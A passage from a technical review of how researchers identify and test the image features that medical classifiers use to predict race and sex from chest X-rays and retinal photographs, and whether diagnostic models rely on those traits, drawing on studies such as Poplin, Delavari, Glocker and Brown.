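| InstructX2X, edits limited to a region | 0.977 | 0.83 |
| InstructX2X, edits anywhere | 0.962 | 0.82 |
| RadEdit | 0.803 | 0.48 |
| BiomedJourney | 0.791 | 0.64 |

InstructX2X, the team's own editor, preserved both traits fairly well even when it could edit anywhere, so limiting the region was not the main reason for its advantage. The losses with the other editors may have occurred because the software made patients look like members of another group, or because it redrew the X-rays without the faint cue that reveals race. Passing X-rays through each editor with no change requested would help to separate these causes, because any loss would then come from the redrawing.

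#### Copying back the original pixels

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, compared editors on 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding. The last column gives the share of edits that made the requested change, had no unintended one and were of good quality:

| Editor | Requested change made (%) | Unintended change (%) | Passed every test (%) |
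|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 93.2 | 9.0 | 78.3 |
| InstructX2X | 92.8 | 8.0 | 79.1 |
| RadEdit | 92.0 | 7.0 | 82.7 |
| New editor, simpler version | 96.3 | 1.4 | 91.8 |
| New editor, full version | 97.4 | 0.8 | 93.5 |

Both versions of the new editor copy the original pixels back outside a mask. The full version also mixes the original and the edit at each step of generating the image. The simpler version did nearly as well, so copying the pixels back may account for much of the advantage. Two readers who did not know which editor had made each image checked the edits for 240 requests and reached similar results. In their review, 93.3 percent of the full version's edits passed every test, compared with 82.1 percent of RadEdit's.

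Afaq and Raza point out that copying keeps the rest of the image the same but does not prove that the mask is in the right place. This is a serious limitation for unexpected capabilities such as predicting race, because nobody knows where to put the mask, whereas a radiologist knows roughly where fluid should go.

Their tests also look for visible findings and defects, while a classifier may respond to changes too faint to see. In areas that were supposed to stay the same, the full version's average error before copying was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five grey levels out of 255. Copying reduced the error to about two levels. Mouton and colleagues showed that changes of up to four levels can reverse a network's answer if they form the right pattern. An editor's errors would not usually form such a pattern by chance, but they could if the editor is rewarded during training for changing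 the classifier's answer.

### Cues that the generator cannot draw or people cannot see

If a generator can't reproduce the cue behind an unexpected capability, a search that uses its edited images will miss that cue. A basic check is to encode and regenerate the images without editing them, then measure the classifier's AUC on the results. If a race classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.80, the generator would have lost much of the relevant information. A stable AUC would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the generator might preserve the classifier's predictions through a pattern that people can't see.

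The same problem can affect edits that change the answer. A dermatologist may notice that the lesion is paler, even though an invisible pattern changed the classifier's answer. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this by testing each successful edit on a second classifier. If 80 of 100 edits also change the second classifier's answer, the score is 0.8. A high score makes it less likely that the edits exploit quirks of one network. A low score is harder to interpret, because the first classifier may use a shortcut that the second never learned.

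Generators also influence which changes people see. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that an edit may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images, or an artefact of the search. It proposes building edits without a generator, using the parts of the image that the classifier depends on. This removes one source of confusion, but the edits may look less realistic and be harder for experts to interpret.

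DeGrave and colleagues kept the generator but changed its training. In the earlier version of their method, a second network compared each edit with real images that the classifier had given the same answer. This could encourage the generator to copy everything typical of those images, including features the classifier ignored. In the new version, the second network compared edits with real images of every kind, so only the classifier's response rewarded changes in a particular direction. The researchers also retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant edits. This agreement makes a chance result unlikely, but generators with the same design could all miss the same features.

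An attribute that passes these checks still needs a test on real images. For the race classifier, researchers could measure collarbone height, upper lung volume and bone contrast in X-rays from another hospital, then predict race from those three measurements alone. An AUC near 0.96 would mean that the measurements contain enough information to account for the capability. An AUC near 0.6 would mean that the features found with StylEx can change the classifier's output but explain little of its accuracy.

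## How were the retinal features behind sex prediction found and checked?

Sex prediction from retinal photographs is the task for which researchers have gone furthest in testing suspected features on real images. One team identified five features and confirmed them on images it had not used to find them. However, these differences between male and female retinas are small and explain only a little of the best networks' performance.

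### A capability that other teams reproduced

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The training photographs came from 284,335 people in UK Biobank and in EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both test groups, which contained 12,026 and 999 people.

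The two test groups came from UK Biobank and EyePACS, which also supplied the training images, so this was internal validation. Most UK Biobank participants are White and do not have diabetes, while most EyePACS patients are Hispanic and have diabetes. The networks did equally well within each group, so they cannot have reached 0.97 just by recognising the source.

Korot and colleagues trained a network on UK Biobank images alone, using Google software that designs networks automatically. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 percent on new UK Biobank images, but its accuracy was only 78.6 percent on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of this drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 85.4 percent in eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4 percent in eyes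 with foveal disease.

Korot and colleagues conclude that the fovea matters for predicting sex. But the network may have done worse on diseased retinas because they look unlike its training images, a problem that also affects test-time ablations. Diabetes, for instance, rarely damages the fovea alone. The network also predicted sex correctly for 77 percent of 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, so poor images still contain much of the information about sex.

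In a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues complained that nobody had replicated the original result and that Poplin and colleagues had not shared their model. Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network on UK Biobank images, reached an accuracy of 82.9 percent and described this as a successful reproduction.

An accuracy of 82.9 percent can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.97. If the network's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each sex, this accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91. The remaining gap could easily come from the amount of training data, since Poplin and colleagues had an additional 1.7 million or so EyePACS images.

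Most recently, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, trained standard networks on photographs from a separate population, in a study with 18 centres across Germany, and predicted sex with 84 percent accuracy. There is now little doubt that retinal photographs reveal sex. The highest figure is still 0.97. OCT, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth, may be a better source than photographs. In *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a team led by Munk reached an AUC of 0.90 with OCT and 0.80 with photographs.

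### Where the heat maps pointed

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps for each of their predictions and showed 100 per prediction to three ophthalmologists, without telling them what the maps were meant to explain. The table gives the percentage of maps in which the doctors agreed that a structure was highlighted:

| Prediction | Blood vessels | Optic disc | No specific structure |
|---|---|---|---|
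| Sex | 71 | 78 | 50 |
| Age | 95 | 33 | 38 |
| Smoking | 91 | 25 | 38 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 | 14 | 54 |
| Body-mass index | 1 | 6 | 99 |

Comparing the rows is more useful than reading the row for sex alone, because the optic disc stood out mainly for sex. The disc is bright and has a sharp edge, so a method that only picked out conspicuous structures would have highlighted it in every row. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than the ones that reached 0.97, and the better networks may have used other features.

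### Testing ideas from ophthalmology

The maps did not show which feature indicated sex, but ophthalmologists suggested many candidates, from the geometry of the vessels to traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues tested one of these suggestions, which was based on X chromosomes. Each cell in a woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a patchwork in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they have no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified them as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the team rejected the idea.

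Next they moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80 percent of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, around the fovea, had a strong effect in about half. The team then marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes of the two structures and the distance between them overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart.

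The researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed by sex. To test whether people could use this difference, they built an online quiz that explained the vessel angles, gave players 50 practice images with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 players averaged 54 percent. This was significantly better than guessing, but only slightly, so the vessel angle is a weak sign of sex, or at least one that people find hard to judge.

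#### Measuring the retina by hand

The letter responded to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2020), which had started from known anatomy and used no network. Yamashita and colleagues photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women in Japan, with an average age of 26, and took 39 measurements of each photograph. These covered the shape of the optic disc, the course of the main vessels, and the colour at eight spots around the disc.

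One measurement is the tessellation index, which is the share of red in a spot's colour, R/(R + G + B). The average colours on the temple side of the disc give an index of 139.5/(139.5 + 91.4 + 40.3) = 0.51 for men and 149.2/(149.2 + 105.6 + 51.9) = 0.49 for women. According to Yamashita and colleagues, men's retinas look redder because the layer beneath the retina is thinner in men and its large vessels show through more clearly. The upper artery on the temple side also left the disc at a wider angle in men (64 degrees, against 58 in women).

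A formula combining the best measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. In a later study of people aged 40 and over, the same approach reached 0.80. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* compares this with the networks' AUC of 0.97 and concludes that the measured features are not sufficient.

Some of these features may reflect the size of the eye rather than the person's sex. In the 2020 study, men's eyes were longer from front to back than women's (25.7 mm against 24.8 mm), and eye length alone would predict sex in that group with an AUC of about 0.67. The later work also found that both men and women with longer eyes tended to have more "masculine" retinas. Eye length is real anatomy, so it would still help explain how sex can be predicted from retinal images, but this would be less surprising than a male or female pattern in the retina itself.

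#### Following children through puberty

A study of schoolchildren gives some of the best evidence that the differences are anatomical. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) photographed 53 boys and 56 girls at one school every year and took 54 measurements of each eye. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5.

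With so few children, each AUC could be off by about 0.1, so the dip at age 9.5 is probably noise. But the rise afterwards coincides with the start of puberty, and there is no obvious reason why a camera artefact or a difference in how staff photographed boys and girls would appear at that age.

Only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls at age 11.5, yet together the measurements predicted sex fairly well. Yamashita and colleagues argue that networks may reach their high accuracy in the same way, by combining many differences, each too small to notice.

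### Letting a network suggest the hypotheses

Hand measurements can only test features that somebody has thought of measuring. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), took their ideas from a network instead, but did not treat its heat maps as an explanation. They used them only to suggest hypotheses, which they then tested on photographs the network had never processed. The study had four phases:

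1. **Training.** The team used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train and test a standard network called VGG16. Its AUC was 0.66 on test images from a public collection and 0.73 on test images from Vancouver General Hospital. A control network trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing.
2. **Inspiration.** The researchers made heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also made feature pictures, for which software alters a photograph step by step until the network's output for "male" or "female" is as high as possible. The "male" pictures gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" ones. From these impressions, the team wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in men".
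3. **Exploration.** They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs from Vancouver, half of them of men. Nine passed at the 5 percent level.
4. **Verification.** They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five passed.

The retest confirmed five differences between the sexes. On average, men's retinas have more points where vessels fork or end, more vessel branches, greater total vessel length, more vessel area in the upper quarter on the temple side, and a darker ring around the optic disc. The table shows all nine retested measurements. Effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

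| Measurement | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 images | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forks and ends of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Vessel area, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
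| Vessel area, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Vessel area, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The article has a small inconsistency, because its results for the 100 photographs contain ten p-values below 0.05, not nine. The tenth is for vessel area in the macula. The text lists this feature among those that passed, but it is missing from the retest.

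### Why the new images mattered

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real difference. If none of the 14 measurements differed between men and women, the first round would produce 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent, if the tests were independent.

Nine passes are far more than the 0.7 expected by chance, but these tests are not independent. If the 50 photographs of men happened to be slightly sharper than those of women, the software that traces vessels would detect more vessels in the men's photographs, and the numbers of forks and branches, the total length and the vessel area would all rise together. One accident of sampling could therefore produce several false positives, and the only way to detect this is to test a new sample.

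The retest also corrected the effect sizes. The difference in vessel forks fell from 0.98 standard deviations to 0.30, and the apparent difference in disc area mostly disappeared. Without the retest, researchers would have reported nine features from the first 100 photographs, with effects several times too large. Effects usually shrink like this when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample, because luck tends to inflate those results.

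Keeping the 4,746 training photographs out of the tests was equally important, because a network can learn a coincidence in its training images. Its feature pictures will then show that coincidence, and measuring the same images would appear to confirm it.

The team corrected the nine p-values using the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The smallest was about 0.0015, which becomes 0.0015 × 9/1 = 0.014. The fifth was about 0.027, which becomes 0.027 × 9/5 = 0.048. The correction did not change which results passed, because the sixth p-value was about 0.12 and would have failed anyway.

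The two weakest of the five results are only narrowly significant. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in one direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because every hypothesis named a direction in advance, but two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave only three of the five below 0.05. The team's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), shows that the 400 photographs came from 297 people. Two eyes of the same person resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the p-values somewhat too small.

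On the other hand, the retest was harder to pass in one respect, because the people in it were much younger. The Vancouver patients whose images went into training were 82 years old on average, and those in the public collection 57, while the people in the two test sets averaged about 43. Features that still hold after such a change in age are unlikely to be specific to elderly eyes. They still need a test at another hospital, because all 500 test photographs came from Vancouver.

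### Teaching the features to ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to see the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing.

The training took about 15 minutes. It consisted of a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9 percent of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal images improved just as much, from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

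An AUC measures how often the man is correctly picked from a random pair, so 65.9 percent is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66. The trained ophthalmologists therefore matched the network's score on the public collection (0.66) and fell somewhat below its score on the Vancouver images (0.73). Part of the difference between the ophthalmologists and the players of Dieck and colleagues' quiz arises because the players had to judge one photograph at a time. Under the bell-curve assumption, someone who is right for 66 percent of pairs would be right for only about 61 percent of single images.

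The improvement shows that experts can learn to make a prediction they previously could not. It is weaker evidence for the five features, because participants could have learned other, undescribed differences from the practice pairs with feedback. A second group given the practice pairs but not the presentation would have separated the effect of the practice from that of the presentation.

### How much the five features explain

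The team confirmed that the features differ between men and women, but not that the network uses them. The feature pictures suggested the hypotheses, but the team never changed a feature in a photograph and measured the effect on the network's output. They could also have measured the network's AUC on a group of men and women with similar vessels and similar brightness around the disc. A sharp drop in AUC would have been good evidence that the network relied on those features or on something closely tied to them.

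The features also don't explain the accuracy of the best networks. The strongest of the five alone would predict sex with an AUC of about 0.58. All five together would reach about 0.65 if they were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because a retina with more vessel forks nearly always has more branches too. An AUC of 0.65 is close to what the team's own network achieved on the public collection, but far below the best networks' 0.97.

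Delavari and colleagues attribute their network's modest performance to its small training set. Poplin and colleagues used about 540 times as many images. Delavari and colleagues also chose a simple network because it gave clearer pictures than a more complex one, which reached an AUC of up to 0.79 in the preprint. A network trained on more than a million images may have learned features that this one did not, so repeating the method with a stronger network might produce a different list of features.

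The darker ring around the disc has the most support from other work. Yamashita and colleagues found lower green and blue values around the disc in young Japanese men, using hand-picked measurements and a different camera. Delavari and colleagues criticise them for not correcting for running 39 tests, but ten of their colour results had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after even a strict correction. The StylEx study of edited images is also consistent with this finding, because making the vessels beneath the retina more visible raised its classifier's predicted probability that a patient was male.

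The vessel features are less certain because the separate network that traced the vessels may have found more of them in men only because they stood out better against the background. This problem also complicates the prediction of race from vessel maps. Research with OCT is inconclusive. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no sex difference in the density of vessels in the macula, but the earlier studies it reviews had conflicting results. It did find that the macula is thinner in women, even after adjustment for eye length, but this difference may be hard to see in a flat photograph.

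### Sex differences in diabetic eye disease

The team later applied the early phases of the method to a question with more medical value. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) examined whether diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels caused by diabetes, looks different in men and women. They selected 2,967 photographs of eyes with the disease from EyePACS, matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

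A network pretrained on everyday photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72, and one pretrained to recognise sex in healthy eyes reached 0.75. The matching was imperfect, since 16 percent of the men's photographs and 9 percent of the women's came from White patients, but the remaining differences are too small to explain these AUCs.

The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In the team's earlier work on healthy eyes, the maps looked similar for both sexes. Delavari and colleagues therefore suggest that women with diabetic retinopathy may be more prone to macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina, and that men may be more prone to proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow.

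The pattern in the maps may reflect how a network divides up the ordinary signs of sex rather than how the disease develops, which would be a simpler explanation. The 2023 article cites a study that did not focus on diabetes, in which a different kind of network drew most of its evidence for "male" from the optic disc and most of its evidence for "female" from the macula.

The 2025 study ends with a hypothesis and has no exploration or verification phase. The matched photographs would be poorly suited to testing the hypothesis, because matching men and women for severity removes much of any difference in how often they develop the proliferative form. A better test, which would not need a network, would follow men and women with diabetes over time and count how many in each group develop macular oedema or new vessels.

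## Does a diagnostic model use every trait it can recognise?

A network trained to predict sex from a retinal image has to rely on some sign of sex. A network trained to detect disease doesn't have to, but its features may still contain information about sex or race. If that information affects the diagnosis, two patients with the same disease could get different results because of their sex or race. Removing the information would benefit patients only if it affects the diagnosis.

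### What a successful probe shows

Researchers usually begin with a probe, which they often build by replacing the last layer of the frozen diagnostic model with a new one that learns to predict the trait. The new layer learns its own weights, so it may combine the features in a way the diagnostic layer does not. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares a probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. The probe should detect any trait that the model uses, but it may also detect traits that the model ignores.

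A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnostic training. Features that respond to edges, brightness and texture preserve much of an image, whatever the network originally learned to do. To measure this effect, Glocker and colleagues probed several networks for race on CheXpert X-rays. The table gives the AUC for separating each group from the others:

| What the network learned before probing | White | Asian | Black |
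|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race about as well from the features of the network trained on photographs, which had not been trained on X-rays, as from those of the disease models. The AUC of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that learning to detect disease taught a network to recognise race. When the team trained a network on disease, sex and race together, its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, so the disease models encoded race much less strongly than they could have.

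Gichoya and colleagues' own probe reached 0.86 for Black patients, and they concluded that disease models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions. A probe can't support that conclusion, and without a baseline, this one doesn't even show that the disease training added anything.

### Cropping and masking the X-rays

If a diagnostic model encodes race, developers may want to remove some of that information from the images before training. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) tested three simple ways of preparing chest X-rays. Cropping keeps a rectangle around the lungs. Masking removes everything outside the lungs except a margin. CLAHE increases the contrast separately in small tiles of the image.

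They trained networks to detect disease on 34,400 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, and repeated each experiment five times. They then probed the networks for race (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic) and tested everything on MIMIC-CXR and 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert. The last column shows how much the AUC for diagnosis differed between racial groups, averaged over diseases.

| Preparation | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Racial gap, CheXpert |
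|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the external AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. Masking lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the external AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping also leaves no sharp mask edge that could itself reveal information.

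However, cropping did not reduce the AUC for race on MIMIC-CXR. The team trained the probes on MIMIC-CXR and used CheXpert only for testing. The drop on CheXpert could therefore mean that the cropped images contain less information about race, or that the signs of race the probes learned from them transfer less well to another hospital. Training a new probe on CheXpert would distinguish between these explanations.

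The racial gaps don't rise and fall with the amount of encoding either. With masking, the external AUC for race was lowest, but the gap was as large as with no preparation. With CLAHE, the gap was smaller, although the AUC for race hadn't changed. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping gave the largest gap of the four (0.035, against 0.033 with no preparation). These differences are small, but they offer little support for the idea that less encoding means fairer diagnoses. The study also has no baseline from a network trained only on photographs, so some or all of the 0.639 may have nothing to do with diagnosis.

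### Unequal errors without any use of race

Much of the concern about encoded race comes from studies of diagnostic errors. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". This mistake is especially harmful if a hospital uses the model to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

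In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three datasets with data on race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80, but the estimate for patients over 80 is based on very few images.

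The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer healthy people wrongly labelled as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues rightly argue that this shows selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more mistakes of both kinds. But this pattern doesn't show that the model recognises the group and treats it differently.

Suppose a model misses 10 percent of severe cases and 50 percent of mild ones in every group of patients. In one group, 80 percent of the sick patients have severe disease, so the model misses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent of them. In another group, only 40 percent have severe disease, so it misses 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 percent. The second group's rate of underdiagnosis is almost twice as high, although the model has no information about group membership.

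Glocker and colleagues tested how much such differences between patients matter. They resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. The first two rows of the table show underdiagnosis, and the last two show the share of pleural effusions that the model detected:

| Measure and dataset | White | Black | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
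|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis, CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Underdiagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Resampling almost eliminated the racial gap in underdiagnosis but did not reduce the gap for effusion. The results were similar when the team trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, which suggests the gaps depend more on the test patients than on what the model learned from a particular hospital.

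The gap for effusion could mean that the model uses race. It could also mean that effusions in Black patients were smaller, or that the labels were less accurate for them, since the labels come from radiologists' reports, which may reflect doctors' biases. Resampling corrects neither problem, because it balances how many patients have an effusion but doesn't balance the size of the effusions or fix the labels.

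Glocker and colleagues looked more directly at whether the model used sex or race by examining the directions in which its features varied most. The main direction separated healthy patients from those with an effusion but showed no clear differences by sex and few by race. However, the model's final scores for effusion differed between Black and White patients, even after resampling. The team concluded that there was no strong evidence that the model used race, but that they could have missed weak effects.

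### Comparing models on the same patients

When models tested on the same patients have different gaps between groups in how often they miss disease, the patients cannot explain the difference. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the trait of interest, the training method and its settings. They then probed the models and compared how often each one missed disease in different groups.

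Models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Effusion is also the condition for which the racial gap found by Glocker and colleagues remained after resampling, so two different methods give some reason to suspect that models use race to detect effusion.

Yang and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence of shortcuts. They are better evidence than a single probe, but a training setting could affect encoding and fairness separately. For example, a setting that discourages a network from learning fine detail might make race harder to read and also change which patients' diseases the network misses.

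Training methods designed to remove shortcuts closed many of the fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of accuracy. This fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and trait, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less about the patient were fairer at other hospitals.

In another example, a model trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed men and women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the same model's underdiagnosis rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. Such a gap therefore depends on the patients and images as well as on what the model has learned, and a test at one hospital can miss it.

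#### Subtracting race from the features

Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion by subtracting patient traits from models' features. Race and sex were easy to read from the features but contributed little to diagnosis. Probes separated Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, yet subtracting race lowered the AUC for chest findings by only 0.0015. How closely a trait was associated with the findings mattered more, explaining about half of the variation in the size of the drop.

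Across four racial groups, the gap between their models' highest and lowest AUC still averaged 0.071, and subtracting race reduced it only to 0.070. Kim and colleagues infer that race, at least in the simple form they removed, does not cause the gap.

However, the subtraction could hardly have changed this particular gap. Removing the linear trace of race subtracts the same amounts from the features of everyone in a racial group. A group's AUC depends only on the order of its patients' disease scores, which stays the same unless the retrained classifier weights the features differently. If a model added 0.1 to the disease score of every Black patient, more of them would pass the cut-off for a diagnosis, but the AUC among Black patients would not change. Comparing rates of missed disease at a fixed cut-off, before and after the subtraction, would be a better test of whether the model uses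 race this way.

The gap of 0.071 also overstates how consistently any one group is at a disadvantage. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767. The group with the lowest AUC varied by finding, and estimates for small groups are unreliable.

#### A foundation model with more encoding

Glocker and colleagues first examined disease models trained on one task from one dataset. A foundation model learns general features from a much larger dataset, and developers then train small classifiers on those features. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared one such model, pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, with the group's earlier disease model on the same resampled CheXpert patients.

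Men and women differed significantly, as did pairs of racial groups, in ten of 12 comparisons along the three main directions of variation in the foundation model's features, against four of 12 for the disease model. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between groups. Their performance at detecting effusion (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was about 11 percent lower for Black patients than the average over all groups.

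This fits the idea that stronger encoding leads to less fair diagnoses, but the comparison covers only two models. The foundation model was also worse overall, and the team could not adjust its internal weights as they had with the disease model. A general model's features may simply be less suited to the task, which would reduce performance most for patients whose disease is harder to see. Yang and colleagues found larger gaps in the diagnoses of CheXzero, another foundation model that encodes race, than in those of radiologists.

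### Changing how strongly a trait is encoded

An experiment can go further than a comparison of existing models by deliberately changing the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* by giving a network two final layers that share the same features, one to predict the disease and the other to predict a trait such as age.

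During training, each final layer produces corrections, called gradients, for the layers below it. The researchers multiply the trait layer's corrections by a chosen number. A positive number pushes the shared layers to encode age, while a negative number reverses the corrections and makes age harder to read. The researchers trained 125 models using 25 values of this number, probed each model for age, and measured how much its error rates varied with age. If encoding age causes unfairness, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

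In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair. The signs for age are the reverse of those in the article because the article measures age encoding by the probe's error.

| Diagnosis and trait | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original (3-year age difference) | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Age difference widened to 11 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
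| Effusion, age | Ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original (19-year age difference) | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion experiments are a good check on the method. It detected a strong shortcut when the researchers made age a better predictor of effusion, and none when they balanced the ages.

These experiments also give the clearest evidence that a probe alone can't show whether a model uses a trait. Brown and colleagues selected models that encoded age about equally well, with probes that predicted it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of the patient's age among the models trained on balanced data, and by 47 percent per decade among those trained on the data with the widened age difference.

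For enlarged hearts, the team compared Black and White patients in CheXpert. Models that encoded race more strongly made errors that were more unequal between the two groups, and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so race was not providing useful medical information. This is the best evidence that a diagnostic model uses race. It is compatible with Glocker and colleagues' weaker findings, because they examined "no finding" and effusion, and a model could use race for one diagnosis but not another.

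The acne result is less clear. The models were much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the correlation with encoding was not significant, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different at different ages. However, the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut for effusion, so age may still have a weak effect.

The method requires training many new models, so it shows what tends to happen with a given dataset and design rather than what one finished model does. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut causes. Reversing the corrections may also remove real signs of disease that are more common in older patients, which could change the errors for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

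### Comparing the weights for two tasks

Developers who want to examine a finished model can compare how its final layer and a probe weigh the same features. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes this for fetal ultrasound:

1. Freeze the diagnostic model and train a probe for each trait.
2. List the weights that the diagnosis and the trait give to the features.
3. Keep only the directions in which the features actually vary from image to image.
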